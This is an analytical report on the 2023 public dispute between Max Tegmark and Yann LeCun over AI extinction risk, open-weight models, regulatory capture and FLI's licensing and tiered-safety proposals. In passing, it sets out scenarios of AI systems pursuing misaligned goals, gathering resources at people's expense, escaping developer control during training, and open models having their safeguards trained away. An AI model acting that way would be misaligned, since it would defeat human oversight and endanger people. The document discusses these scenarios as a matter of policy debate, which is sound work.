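# Max Tegmark and Yann LeCun on open-source AI, regulation and the charge of regulatory capture

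## The two men and their dispute before October 2023

Max Tegmark and Yann LeCun spent much of 2023 arguing in public about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity and what governments should do about it. Tegmark, a physicist, leads a campaign group that wants binding rules for the most powerful AI systems. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, which owns Facebook, thinks the fear is misplaced and rules on research are harmful. On 29 October 2023, seven months into their dispute, LeCun replied to Tegmark on the social network X and accused Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of trying to capture the regulation of their industry.

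Tegmark worked in cosmology before he turned to machine learning. In 2023 he was a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he did "AI and physics research" (Complexity Digest, *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). He was also president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that he and others founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. Its backers included Elon Musk's foundation. His book *Life 3.0* contains a story about a group that secretly uses AI to take over the world. He told an interviewer in 2023 that he had made the group secretive because he could not imagine a society that let companies announce such a project openly.

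LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton for their work on neural networks. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* credits him above all with work on computer vision, on software that reads printed and handwritten characters, and on convolutional networks, a design that finds patterns in images. In 2023 he worked at Meta and held a chair at New York University. Bengio and Hinton both warned about AI that spring, while LeCun was sceptical of such warnings.

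Regulatory capture, a term that recurs throughout the dispute, occurs when a regulated industry or its leading firms shape the rules to serve their own interests, for example by keeping competitors out. The economist George Stigler made the classic argument in 1971 that industries often seek regulation for this reason. A large company can easily absorb the cost of a ten-million-dollar licence that may put a start-up out of business, so it has a motive to lobby for the requirement.

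The other term is the open-weight model. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. A developer can keep them on its own servers and sell access, as OpenAI does with GPT-4, or it can publish them. Once they are published, anyone can run the model, modify it or train away its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023 in sizes of up to 70 billion parameters, was the leading example that year. Meta allowed commercial use by all but the very largest companies, which needed its permission, and did not release the training data. Llama 2 was therefore not strictly open-source software, although both men usually called it "open source". LeCun wrote that autumn that the wave of interest in the first Llama had convinced Meta's leadership that the benefits of an open release would far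 outweigh the risks.

### The pause letter

FLI published its open letter in late March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) reproduces a passage that describes the labs as "locked in an out-of-control race". FLI's staff wrote the text after consulting Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused organisations.

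A few days later, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) narrowed the request. The pause would affect only the few developers able to train systems more powerful than GPT-4, and not other research or products already on the market. Since nobody could measure a system's power directly, the staff suggested using the total computation in a training run as a proxy and applying the pause above some threshold. They also noted that the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had acknowledged the risks and called for regulation, and guessed that the labs would welcome a pause if all of them had to observe it. Anyone who suspected an understanding between campaigners and labs could point to that passage, although the pause would have restricted those same labs.

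The letter drew suspicion at once. In a post quoted in Tech Policy Press' *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems*, Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist with no open-weight model to defend, wrote: "I suspect that it will benefit the companies that it is supposed to regulate". This was an early version of the capture charge. Narayanan also complained that the letter fed hype about AI and drew attention away from harms already occurring.

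Kahn (2023) reported in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* that more than 1,100 people had signed the letter by 29 March, including Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Emad Mostaque had also signed. His company, Stability AI, made the popular image generator Stable Diffusion and gave its weights away, so his signature makes it harder to see the letter as a move by closed labs against open ones.

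Neither Altman nor Hassabis signed the letter, though some press accounts count them among the signatories. Altman's name appeared on an early version of the list but was gone by the time Patriquin (2023) reported on the letter in *Yoshua Bengio signs open letter calling for a six-month halt*. FLI admitted that people had maliciously added false names before the official release. IoT World Today's *Musk, Wozniak Support Pausing the Training of 'Powerful' AI* found a few signers from Google, DeepMind and Microsoft and none from OpenAI.

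Altman and Hassabis did sign a different text, the one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published on 30 May 2023. Its signatories declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei also signed, so all three executives whom LeCun accused in October had signed it. The distinction matters for the capture charge because the May statement did not commit its signatories to a pause or any particular rule, so an executive could sign it and still start a larger training run.

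LeCun publicly rejected the pause letter, writing "I disagree with its premise" in a post he later deleted. He explained his reasons in a conversation with Andrew Ng, the founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, transcribed as *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*. He called a delay in research "a new wave of obscurantism". He supported regulating products that reach the public, as governments already do with drugs, cars and aircraft, but opposed regulating research and development, which he thought would only reduce the knowledge people need to make the technology safer. He drew a parallel with the Ottoman Empire, which by his account stopped the printing press to protect religious and political authority and became an intellectual backwater.

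LeCun did not dismiss the worry that a handful of companies would gain power from AI. He wanted to regulate their products, and he expected OpenAI's lead to be short because most of its ideas had come from work that others had published. He also classed GPT-4 as product development, so by his own rule it could be regulated. An open-weight release is harder to classify under that rule because it is both a publication that other researchers build on and a finished system that anyone can obtain.

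Tegmark and LeCun continued the argument on Twitter, now X. Answering Tegmark that spring, LeCun wrote that until someone had a halfway credible design for human-level AI, they were "discussing the sex of angels". At worst, he added, engineers would fail to find a way to make such systems safe and so would not deploy them. In another post he wrote that engineers achieve safety through continuous, iterative refinement, as they had with jet engines. Nine days before the two men met on stage, he told reporters at a press event in Paris that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*).

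LeCun's position in these posts depends on two assumptions that he did little to defend: that developers will see the danger before it arrives, and that a company in a commercial race, Meta included, will stop when it sees the danger. Tegmark doubted both, and told the debate's moderator that commercial pressure had already "thrown all our wisdom out the window".

### The Munk Debate

Tegmark and LeCun debated each other at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto on 22 June 2023, as part of the Munk Debates, a Canadian public debate series. The motion was that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Tegmark and Bengio argued for it, and LeCun argued against it with Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognition at the Santa Fe Institute.

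Tegmark opened by arguing that the "blast radius" of a mistake or a crime grows with the technology, from a rock that can kill one person to a nuclear bomb that can kill a city. He then turned to LeCun's post about iterative refinement, arguing that learning from accidents works for weaker technologies but fails for one so powerful that the first serious accident might leave nobody to learn from it. Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-made summary of the recording, lists three routes to disaster that he named, which he had also described in an interview with The Hub (2023). First, an AI might pursue a goal that does not match ours, much as people have driven species extinct while clearing forest for money. Second, someone who wants to kill as many people as possible might get hold of a superintelligent system, a risk he linked on stage to open-source AI in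 particular. Third, companies, armies and governments that hand their decisions to machines might outcompete those that do not, until humans have given away control without any attack.

In Machine Learning Street Talk's *Munk Debate on AI Commentary*, Tim Scarfe and David Foster objected that Tegmark never credibly explained how extinction would come about. That is fair for the first two routes, which he sketched in a few sentences each. He would presumably have replied with his comparison to medicines. Regulators require a new drug's maker to prove it safe, rather than waiting for someone else to prove it dangerous, and he wanted the same burden of proof for powerful AI.

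LeCun treated safety as an engineering problem that nobody can solve before the machine exists. He told The Hub that asking for safe human-level AI today is like asking for safe turbojets in 1930. He criticised existing systems more strongly than many of his opponents did, calling chatbots such as ChatGPT, which produce text one word after another, "intrinsically unsafe" even if scaled up to human level. But he did not believe that scaling would get them there, and he bet that they would disappear within five years. He proposed replacing them with what he calls objective-driven AI, a system that plans its actions to satisfy goals and safety constraints that its designers have built in. Engineers would start with something about as clever as a mouse, test it in isolation, and add intelligence in steps. Such a machine would have no urge to dominate, he argued, because that urge comes from the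 evolution of social species and has no necessary link with intelligence. He conceded that nobody had built the design and that "we don't know if it works".

He also made the case for open source that he would repeat in the autumn. If people are going to get much of their knowledge through AI systems, he said, millions of people should be able to inspect and correct those systems, as they can with Wikipedia. He argued that well-meaning users outnumber malicious ones, are better funded and will have more powerful AI. He cited the software that social networks already use to take down hate speech and terrorist propaganda.

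When the speakers discussed whether intelligence is good in itself, Tegmark said that it is a tool, and that a more intelligent Hitler would have been worse for the world. By LeCun's later account, he asked Tegmark why he was not worried that some of the students in his nuclear physics class "could be baby Hitlers". The retort has some force. Universities teach dangerous subjects openly, relying on the fact that a student would still need a laboratory, material and accomplices to build a bomb. The retort works best against the claim that AI will spread hazardous knowledge, but Tegmark feared a system that would also do the work. He had told The Hub that an AI might get through a year's research in nine hours, including research on a bioweapon.

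Tegmark and LeCun were far apart on the size of the existential risk from AI. Karl von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, a review written from Tegmark's side, understood Tegmark to put it above 10%. He understood LeCun to put it level with the risk of an asteroid wiping us out, which Tegmark gave as one in a hundred million. Bengio, Tegmark's debate partner, said that GPT-4 and its predecessor had changed his mind about how soon superhuman AI might come. Mitchell, LeCun's partner, called the existential-risk scenario unfounded speculation that distracts from disinformation and bias. She had remarked before the debate that "it's also great marketing" for a company to call its system powerful enough to destroy humanity.

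### The vote

At the start, 67% of the audience voted for the motion and 33% against, and 92% said they might change their minds. The electronic voting system failed at the end of the evening, so the organisers collected the closing vote by email. Von Wendt found a result of 61% to 39% at the end of the video, but the organisers later posted a tally of 64% to 36%, which this report uses.

Accounts of the swing still differ by a point. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists a swing of 3% and a win for LeCun and Mitchell, while Global Nerdy and others give 4%. Rounding can explain the difference, since a fall from 67.4% to 63.6% is nearly four points but becomes three when the figures are rounded to 67% and 64%.

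A shift this small shows very little about who argued better. The organisers did not publish how many people answered the email, and those who answered may differ from those who did not. Even if 500 people had replied and were a random sample of the hall, the margin of error would have been about four points. A majority also shrinks when both camps switch sides at the same rate. If 9% of each camp had changed sides, the larger camp would have lost six points and gained three, producing the reported result even if neither team was more persuasive. The organisers' notice, Munk Debates (2023), is therefore wrong to report that only 3 percent of the audience changed their opinions, because three points is the net movement and many more people may have switched in both directions. The firmer finding is that close to two-thirds of those who answered still saw an existential threat after hearing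 LeCun's case.

### Where the sides talked past each other

The most useful commentary came from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who agreed with the motion and tried to work out why the debate had settled so little. Byrnes (2023) lists five confusions in *Munk AI debate*, one of which concerns LeCun. LeCun held that there was no existential risk because engineers will deal with it, whereas Tegmark and Bengio wanted people to acknowledge the risk so that engineers would deal with it. Byrnes compares this to fire in a city. An outside observer can reasonably say that fires rarely spread from street to street, but the fire chief, whose work keeps them from spreading, has to think about the danger constantly.

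The speakers also argued about how soon dangerous AI might arrive and whether language models would lead to it, although the motion mentioned neither a date nor a method. LeCun, like his opponents, thought that human-level AI might come within 5 to 20 years, though by a route other than language models. His teammate Mitchell thought it was nowhere in sight. Byrnes also complains that both teams relied on mood as much as on argument, and that Mitchell's point about distraction rests on the assumption that the risk is negligible, which was the question being debated.

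Byrnes says his own disagreement with LeCun is technical. LeCun believes he knows, in outline, how to build a human-level AI that stays subservient. Byrnes has studied the proposal and thinks it would produce systems that pursue their own interests with no regard for people. Much else depends on whether LeCun is right, including his answer on malicious users, because good people cannot defend themselves with powerful, obedient AI if nobody knows how to make it obedient.

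The remaining confusion, between the size of the danger and the right policy, is the most relevant to what happened in October. All four debaters and the moderator kept moving from whether AI threatens humanity to whether governments should restrict it, as though an answer to one settled the other. Byrnes's own views show that the questions are separate, since he put the chance of human extinction from AI within fifty years above 10% but mildly opposed the ban on large training runs that campaigners were then proposing.

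## LeCun's case: fear of AI helps a few companies take control

By the autumn of 2023 LeCun was arguing less about whether AI could cause human extinction and more that a few large AI companies would gain if governments believed it could. "They want regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety," he told the Financial Times in an interview that PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn* dates to 19 October, just under two weeks before the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. He attributed the demand for controls to a "superiority complex" among leading companies that believed only they could develop AI safely.

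Others had already raised the charge. Narayanan had suspected in March that the pause letter would benefit the companies it was meant to restrain. In September the venture capitalist Bill Gurley, whose firm Benchmark had invested in Uber, warned a Los Angeles conference about regulatory capture in AI and quoted Stigler. Fortune (2023) reported that the audience shouted "Regulation is the friend of the incumbent!" Ten days after his interview, LeCun named those he accused.

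### The posts of 29 October

Tegmark started the exchange on X by quoting another post and asking LeCun for "arguments rather than acronyms". He thanked Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, for realising that "snark and corporate lobbying alone" could not refute the arguments for existential risk. He credited those arguments to Alan Turing, Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. DailyAI reproduces his post but only links to the one he quoted, so it is unclear which acronyms he meant.

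Tegmark's phrase "corporate lobbying" presumably referred to Meta's. LeCun applied it to the three executives on Tegmark's own list, replying that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei "are the ones doing massive corporate lobbying at the moment" and were trying to capture the regulation of the industry. He said Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to people lobbying for a ban on open AI research and development.

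Those famous sentences open a much longer argument. *Regulate Us!*, a thread on the discussion forum Scanalyst, preserves it. LeCun wrote that if the scientists' campaigns succeeded, governments would regulate open-source AI out of existence. A small number of companies on the American West Coast and in China would then control the AI platforms. Because those platforms would hold most human knowledge and culture, the companies would also control people's "entire digital diet", at the expense of democracy and cultural diversity. He told Tegmark that they would both call this a catastrophe.

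LeCun also wrote that the vast majority of academics were on his side and that engineers could build powerful AI that stays under human control. He added that anyone who wants to regulate research must assume that researchers and their employers are "incompetent, reckless, self-destructive, or evil".

LeCun accused the executives of seeking regulatory capture and the scientists of making it easier. He did not suggest in his reply that a company had paid Tegmark, Hinton or Bengio. Two days later he told Hinton that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to protect their business, according to Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023).

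Several news reports blurred this distinction. LeCun wrote of "your" fear-mongering campaigns, meaning those of Tegmark and his fellow scientists. NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim*, a CNBC story, and Tech Newsday's *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023) both wrongly attributed the campaigns to the executives. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* presented the post as a message to Hinton, Bengio and Russell, and named Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, in place of Amodei. DailyAI said LeCun had complained that talk of extinction distracts from worker exploitation, a subject he did not raise in the reply.

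### Lobbying and sincerity

LeCun gave no example of the lobbying. He could have cited Altman, who had asked a Senate committee in May to create an agency that would license powerful models. NBC Chicago reported that Hassabis's company, DeepMind, was closely informing the British government's approach before the summit. The companies had access to governments, and the dispute is over what they wanted from that access.

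Hassabis replied on 31 October, denying that DeepMind was seeking regulatory capture and saying he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments. He divided AI's risks into near-term harms such as deepfakes and bias, misuse by "bad actors", and the longer-term problem of controlling artificial general intelligence, by which he meant AI able to surpass people at every task. He argued that governments should start discussing that last problem early, rather than "on the eve of some of these dangerous things happening".

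Hassabis's denial does little to settle the charge, since he is the one accused. Part of his answer also gives LeCun's worry some support. Hassabis described misuse as a matter of "proliferation" and "access to these systems", and a government that agreed would have a reason to restrict open-weight models. This does not show that he held the view for commercial reasons.

LeCun wavered on whether the executives believed what they were saying. On 31 October he joked that at least one big technology company was "not lying about AI existential risk", which implied that others were. Within days he wrote that he knew Hassabis, at least, was sincere. The charge of regulatory capture could still be true, since a company may honestly fear a technology and also press for rules that suit it. But LeCun would then have to show that the rules the companies wanted would hurt their competitors more than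 themselves, and his reply described no particular rule.

Andrew Ng, who had joined LeCun in opposing the pause, made a harsher accusation the same week. Ng co-founded the research team Google Brain and once taught Altman at Stanford. He wrote in his newsletter, The Batch (2023), on 25 October that he had sought out people who feared extinction and asked them how it could happen. They described, among other things, a bioweapon made with AI's help. He remained unpersuaded and predicted that such claims would "cause serious harm". He then told *The Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies, which he did not name, were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" to avoid competition from open-source developers.

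Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google "so that I could speak freely about the existential threat". This is good evidence against Ng, since Hinton is unlikely to be issuing a warning on Google's behalf if he gave up his job there to issue it. The fear also predates any company that might profit from it, since Turing, the first name on Tegmark's list, predicted before his death in 1954 that machines would eventually take control. Neither point refutes LeCun's argument, though, because lobbyists can use a warning just as easily when it is sincere.

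Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, combined the two accusations. Business Insider reported that she called the belief in existential risk a "quasi-religious ideology" without scientific support and wrote that Big Tech was using it to promote products and strengthen its position. She objected partly because the subject drew attention away from harms such as copyright theft and lost jobs, while LeCun's concern was open source.

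### From research rules to a "digital diet"

LeCun did not explain how research rules would kill open-source AI, but a law that made developers responsible for preventing misuse of their models could have that effect. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off offenders, but a company that has published the weights can do neither. The law would therefore raise the first company's costs and come close to prohibiting the second from publishing weights at all.

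Closed developers also had a reason to want such a law. In a memo that leaked earlier in 2023, a Google employee warned that open-source developers were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. The memo shows that someone at Google saw open models as serious competition, though it does not establish company policy.

LeCun went too far in calling the result inevitable. A rule that applied only to the largest training runs would not affect most open-source developers, and FLI's staff had suggested limiting the pause in that way. Meta would be the developer most exposed to such a rule, and it could easily afford the lawyers. LeCun's prediction is much more plausible for a strict licensing system that covers small models than for a reporting duty that covers only a few giant ones.

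He was also optimistic about how far openness spreads power. He again drew a comparison with Wikipedia, arguing that only open platforms could reflect "the entirety of human knowledge and culture". In other posts that October he described a process that might achieve this, in which someone releases a free base model, volunteers around the world fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples and corrections), and companies build products on top. Volunteers can divide up the fine-tuning, as they do the writing of an encyclopedia, but they cannot easily divide up the training of the base model, which costs millions of dollars. Users of an open model do gain real independence, because they can alter their copy and keep it if the publisher changes course, but they still depend on a few companies for the next model. Llama 2 came from Meta, and a successor would come only if Meta or some other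 rich organisation chose to release one.

LeCun's fear about the "digital diet" rests on his earlier forecast to the Financial Times that people will stop using search engines and will deal with the digital world through AI assistants. If he is right, whoever trains the assistants will have more influence over what people read than any newspaper owner has had. This is the most persuasive part of his case, and Tegmark could accept all of it, since the story in his book *Life 3.0* is about a small group that uses AI to take over the world. The two men disagreed about whether regulation would help such a group or stop it.

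### Whether open AI would be safe

A monopoly over AI might still be the lesser evil if open-source AI could kill everyone, so LeCun's argument depends on his belief that it will not. In the interview he called the idea "preposterous" and the debate premature until somebody has a design that can match a cat's ability to learn. He compared regulating advanced AI now to regulating jet airlines in 1925. He expected machines to surpass people in most domains one day but still do "our bidding".

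His reply to Tegmark relies on the objective-driven AI he had proposed in Toronto, which people would control by setting its objectives and guardrails. He had sketched the design in 2022, and The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* lists its six modules as a configurator, perception, a world model, cost, an actor and short-term memory. The world model predicts the results of a possible action, the cost module scores them, and the actor looks for actions with low scores. A guardrail would be a part of the cost module that gives harmful outcomes high scores. The method fails if the world model predicts badly or if the designers leave a harmful outcome out of the scoring.

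When LeCun discussed this approach in June, he conceded that "we don't know if it works". In October he told Tegmark he knew that safe and controllable AI was possible. Both statements can be true, because such AI may be possible even if this design fails. But that possibility alone is weak support for leaving research unregulated.

The guardrail argument also fits awkwardly with open release. LeCun wrote that "we" set the guardrails, but anyone who downloads an open system can reset them. Hinton attacked this weakness on 31 October by sarcastically proposing to "open source nuclear weapons too to make them safer", on the theory that the good guys will always have bigger ones. LeCun had already rejected the comparison, writing that autumn that nuclear weapons exist to destroy cities while AI amplifies human intelligence. In another post he pointed out that someone who gets instructions for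 a bioweapon from a chatbot must still do the difficult laboratory work. That was a reasonable answer for the chatbots of 2023, but it is weaker for the machines LeCun himself expected, which would be smarter than their users.

LeCun cited no survey of his colleagues' opinions. He also treated two beliefs as one, that AI research should be open and that doomsday is unlikely, although a researcher can easily hold either without the other. He exaggerated when he called Tegmark, Bengio, Hinton and Russell "singular-but-vocal exceptions". The Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, for one, had just backed a paper on AI's risks with Hinton and Bengio. LeCun may still have been right about the majority, but that same month he was urging a "silent majority" of AI scientists to speak up, and nobody can count scientists who haven't stated their views.

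LeCun's claim that research rules insult researchers is his weakest supporting argument. He accepted safety rules for cars, drugs and aircraft without supposing that their makers are evil. Governments regulate competent, decent people because they make mistakes and because competitors push them to hurry. The claim is also hard to reconcile with his accusation against Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. He thought they were willing to shape the law against their rivals, yet he wanted the public to trust them and their organisations with unregulated research. He could answer that even a greedy executive does not want to die, but that would not protect anyone from an executive who misjudges the danger.

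### Products, research and computation

As he had in the spring, LeCun distinguished between regulating products and regulating research. "Regulating product deployment is fine," he wrote on 1 November, and he thought it necessary for life-critical uses such as driving assistance. He opposed rules on research and development, "particularly with arbitrary limits on computation levels".

A recent example was the executive order that President Biden signed on 30 October. It set a compute threshold, requiring developers to report training runs of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to the government. In a post that week LeCun recalled an American export control on computers faster than one gigaflop (a billion operations a second), a limit that Sony's PlayStation 2 games console exceeded in 2000. A fixed limit can quickly go out of date, as that one did, but a government can revise it. LeCun's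 deeper objection was that computation measures the size of an experiment and is a poor guide to what anyone will do with the result.

Ng made a similar distinction. He favoured "thoughtful regulation" but called proposals to require licences for AI a "massively, colossally dumb idea" that would crush innovation, SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. Licensing gives the charge of regulatory capture a specific policy to target, which LeCun's reply did not. In December, Ng told a Senate forum that fears of catastrophe were "vastly overhyped" (Ng (2023), in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*).

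The distinction between research and products works well for a medical chatbot or a car, because regulators can test the finished product for its intended use, regardless of how much computation went into it. It works less well for open-weight models, which are both research and products, and it does not cover dangers that appear before a product exists, such as a developer losing control of a system during training or a thief copying its weights. LeCun thought such dangers too remote to justify a law, while Tegmark considered them the main reason to have one.

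Governments were less concerned about extinction that week than either man's posts implied. At the Bletchley Park summit, which LeCun had said he would attend, 28 countries backed a paper calling for closer scrutiny of the next generation of language models. But in the closed sessions, participants mostly agreed on nearer-term harms, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*.

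## Tegmark's case and what his institute asked for

Tegmark replied to LeCun that the argument for AI being dangerous is older than any AI company, and that whether AI could kill everyone is a separate question from whether developers should publish their models. Shortly after his reply of 29 October, LeCun wrote that Tegmark had asked him "(again)" why AI won't kill us all, and was now claiming that existential risk was "disconnected from the question of open source AI". Since this is an opponent's paraphrase, Tegmark's case is easier to judge from an essay he wrote for TIME magazine in April and from the proposals that he and FLI sent to governments, three of them within a week of the quarrel on X.

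### An argument older than the companies

Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, took his main argument from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965, Good argued that a machine that surpassed every human at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave people far behind. Tegmark added that people already use each generation of technology to build the next over periods of years, but that the same cycle might take weeks or hours once machines needed no human help with the research.

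This argument does not depend on OpenAI or chatbots. Tegmark thought it naive to assume that training ever larger language models was the fastest route to superintelligence (intelligence far beyond the human level), so LeCun's low opinion of those models does not weaken his case. Both men expected machines to surpass people in most domains one day. Tegmark expected a machine with almost any open-ended goal to protect itself and gather resources at people's expense, while LeCun expected it to pursue only the goals its designers gave it.

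Good's argument is weaker on how fast machines would improve than on whether they would. A machine that designs better machines must still wait for experiments to finish and for factories to make chips, and neither Good nor Tegmark showed that those delays would shrink to hours.

Tegmark also raised the question of other AI researchers' motives. Most researchers, he wrote, including those who work on safety and ethics, get money from large technology companies or from nonprofits funded by technology philanthropists, so a cynic would expect them to play the danger down. He preferred more innocent explanations, such as the difficulty of imagining exponential change. This was prudent, because a cynic could say something similar about FLI and its donors.

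Tegmark criticized the AI industry for doing four things with powerful AI that older writing on the subject had warned against: teaching it to code, connecting it to the internet, letting outsiders build it into their own programs, and starting an arms race. He still believed that the heads of the companies meant well, and he commended those who had spoken publicly about the danger.

Tegmark also cited a survey in which, he wrote, half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. The 2022 survey behind this figure asked about outcomes as bad as extinction, and fewer than one in five of the researchers invited replied, so it is poor evidence of what the whole field believed. It is still hard to reconcile with LeCun's claim that the vast majority of academics agreed with him.

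### Whether risk and open source are separate questions

Tegmark was logically right to separate them, and his own research shows why. That autumn LeCun endorsed another user's post saying that safety researchers, including Tegmark, were doing excellent research on the inner workings of open models such as Llama 2. They could do this research because Meta had released the weights.

Whether the separation holds in policy depends on how one expects the disaster to happen. A developer's plan to publish a model hardly matters if the developer loses control of it during training, but it matters a great deal if a terrorist uses the model to make a pathogen.

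FLI worried about both, so it joined the two questions that its president had separated. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (September 2023) asked governments to restrict open-source AI "based on capability thresholds", to keep powerful models away from malicious actors. It argued that training a powerful model takes a huge data centre, but once someone has published or stolen the weights, ordinary consumer hardware may be enough to retrain the model for cyberattacks or for designing pathogens.

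The two men argued about regulation again in late November, and this time Cédric O, a former French minister, joined in against Tegmark. In *Hinton vs LeCun vs Ng vs Tegmark vs O*, Marcus, a cognitive scientist, declared Tegmark the clear winner. Marcus frequently criticizes LeCun and wanted strict rules himself, so his verdict carries little weight.

### What FLI asked for

On 24 October, five days before LeCun's reply, Tegmark took part in one of the AI forums that Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, was holding for senators. In *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum*, Tegmark (2023) divided AI into narrow systems built for one task, controllable general-purpose systems, and "uncontrollable" systems that far exceed people at virtually all cognitive tasks. He argued that narrow and controllable systems could deliver nearly all the benefits anyone had thought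 of so far.

Tegmark wanted highly capable general-purpose systems, and narrow ones in risky uses such as critical infrastructure, to pass an independent audit and obtain a licence before deployment. Developers would have to prove that their systems were suitable. Nobody would get a licence to develop uncontrollable AI, at least until there were reliable ways to keep it in check. Companies would have to register large purchases of computing power and large training runs.

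Tegmark called publishing a model's weights "an irreversible act". He wrote that auditors should assess the danger of publication in advance, and that the licence should limit publication where necessary.

LeCun distinguishes between regulating products and regulating research. By that distinction, licensing a system before deployment regulates products, registering training runs or refusing permission to develop a whole class of AI regulates research, and limiting the publication of weights regulates both.

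FLI repeated the call for licences the next day in *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023), a joint open letter with Encode Justice, a youth movement of nearly 900 people, to eight members of Congress. The letter backed a tiered federal system like the one Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed, with the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models. It also urged Congress not to let industry voices dominate the discussion. Yet Altman had asked the Senate for licensing in May, and on this point FLI came closest to the companies that LeCun accused.

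FLI had taken a similar position in Brussels. In July, *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) set out what the institute wanted from the EU's AI Act, then in its final negotiations. Its definition of general-purpose AI covered any system that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks, "including as open-source software", with no minimum size. An outside body would assess each system. The provider would have to check who its customers were, monitor how they used the system, and restrict or withdraw access if it found a risk, though a company cannot withdraw access to weights it has already published.

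Brakel and Uuk wanted the largest companies to bear the burden. They opposed a clause that would have let a provider escape its duties by ruling out high-risk uses in the instructions, because smaller firms that built on the model would then have borne the whole cost. They argued that the original developers were among the best-funded companies in the world and could absorb the expense. However, an open-source group whose model fitted the definition would have faced the same assessment as OpenAI.

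### The four tiers

The most detailed plan is in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy*, released on 30 October 2023, the day after LeCun's reply. The Safety Standards Policy sorts AI systems into four tiers. The institute borrowed the tiers, and most of the descriptions of dangerous capabilities, from a voluntary policy that Anthropic had written for itself, and attached legal requirements to them.

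| Tier | Compute trigger | Capability trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | None | No meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program or a language model from 2018 | Nothing | Nothing |
| ASL-2 | None | Early signs of dangerous abilities that are not yet useful in practice | Registration with a national authority | Safety audits by national authorities wherever people can use the model |
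| ASL-3 | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | A substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse, or a low level of autonomy | National authority approves a safety plan | National authorities approve a numerical limit on the risk of major harm |
| ASL-4 | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | Potential to enable AI that matches human experts at all economically valuable mental work | International agency approves a safety plan | International agency certifies a formal proof of safety, including a kill-switch that nobody can remove |

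A system enters a tier if it meets either trigger. Its developer then has to satisfy the regulator, much as a drug company does. FLI wanted every system that did not meet the standards to be paused immediately, while governments were still writing those standards into law.

The computation needed to train Llama 2 shows how far the compute triggers were from the open models of 2023. Training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Two of the six go into the model's prediction and four into working out how to adjust the parameter. The largest Llama 2 has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens:

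6 × (70 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (2 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 8.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP

FLI's lower compute trigger is about 120 times as high. Even Llama 3.1, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model from 2024, took only about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train by the same arithmetic. The EU later chose 10<sup>25</sup> as the threshold for presuming that a general-purpose model belongs to its higher-risk class, according to the Brussels think tank CFG. FLI's lower trigger was ten times as high, but a developer who passed it would have faced much heavier duties. FLI also wanted regulators to be able to lower the triggers as training became more efficient.

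The capability triggers are much stricter. FLI's example for ASL-2 is a model that can give instructions for a bioweapon, but only ones that are unreliable or that a search engine could find. LeCun described chatbots in almost the same terms that autumn, writing that one might "save you a bit of time" compared with searching for such instructions. By his description, Llama 2 and many smaller models would plausibly have belonged in ASL-2.

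For Meta this would have meant registering its data, model and computing plans before training, reporting incidents afterwards, and submitting to audits wherever people could use the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can start in one country and add others as it passes their audits. But people in any country can download published weights, so an open release would have had to satisfy all countries with auditors at the same time.

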